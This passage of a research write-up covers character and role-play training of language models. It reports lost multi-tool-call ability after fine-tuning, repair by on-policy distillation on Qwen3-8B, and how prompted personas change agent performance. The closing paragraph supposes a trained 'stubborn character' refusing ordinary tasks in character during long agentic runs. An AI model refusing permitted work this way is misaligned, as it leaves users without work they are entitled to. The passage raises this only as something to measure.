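| Recognising that no tool is suitable | 79.7 | 9.0 | 81.6 |
| Overall score | 24.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |

The model could still make a simple tool call, but it almost never made several at once and rarely avoided calling a tool when none was suitable. This looks more like a new tendency to make exactly one call, possibly learned from its training dialogues, than a general loss of reasoning.

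The team repaired the damage with on-policy distillation. The original Qwen3-8B writes a reply, and the role-play model, acting as teacher, gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then uses the reward

r = log p_teacher − log p_student

A token that the original model gives a high probability and the role-play model gives a low one gets a negative reward and becomes less common. Where the two models agree, almost nothing changes, so the original keeps most of its other skills. After this stage, it scored 90.1 for character consistency on the game's own characters, compared with 85.1 for the untouched model and 90.9 after SFT.

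After the first round of distillation, the student had picked up the teacher's manner but scored only 9.5 on questions about the game's world, compared with the teacher's 34.3. A second round, restricted to dialogues about that world, raised the student's score to 32.9 without weakening its ability to use tools.

Role-play training may therefore be able to avoid most of the loss in accuracy and usefulness, but newer models may also gain less from it. When the team applied the same process to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it found no comparable improvement, because that model already stayed in character well.

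### Long tasks

The evidence on longer tasks is much weaker. The overall scores in the KuaiRP table equal one-tenth of the sum of three results for single requests, so they apparently exclude multi-step tasks. *Open Character Training* lists programming, creative writing and agentic tasks among the things a deeper study could test. A later test of its models as agents measured how recognisable their personas were in e-mails.

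Prompted personas give some reason for concern. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave agents demographic personas irrelevant to their tasks, and performance changed on most of the tasks tested. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by as much as 19% with racial personas. A trained persona could have a larger effect because nobody can remove it by editing the prompt, or a smaller one if it fades during tool use, as the e-mail results suggest.

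A test of trained characters would also have to record why each task failed. A stubborn character has many chances to refuse over fifty steps, and a plain success rate would count an in-character refusal the same as a wrong calculation.
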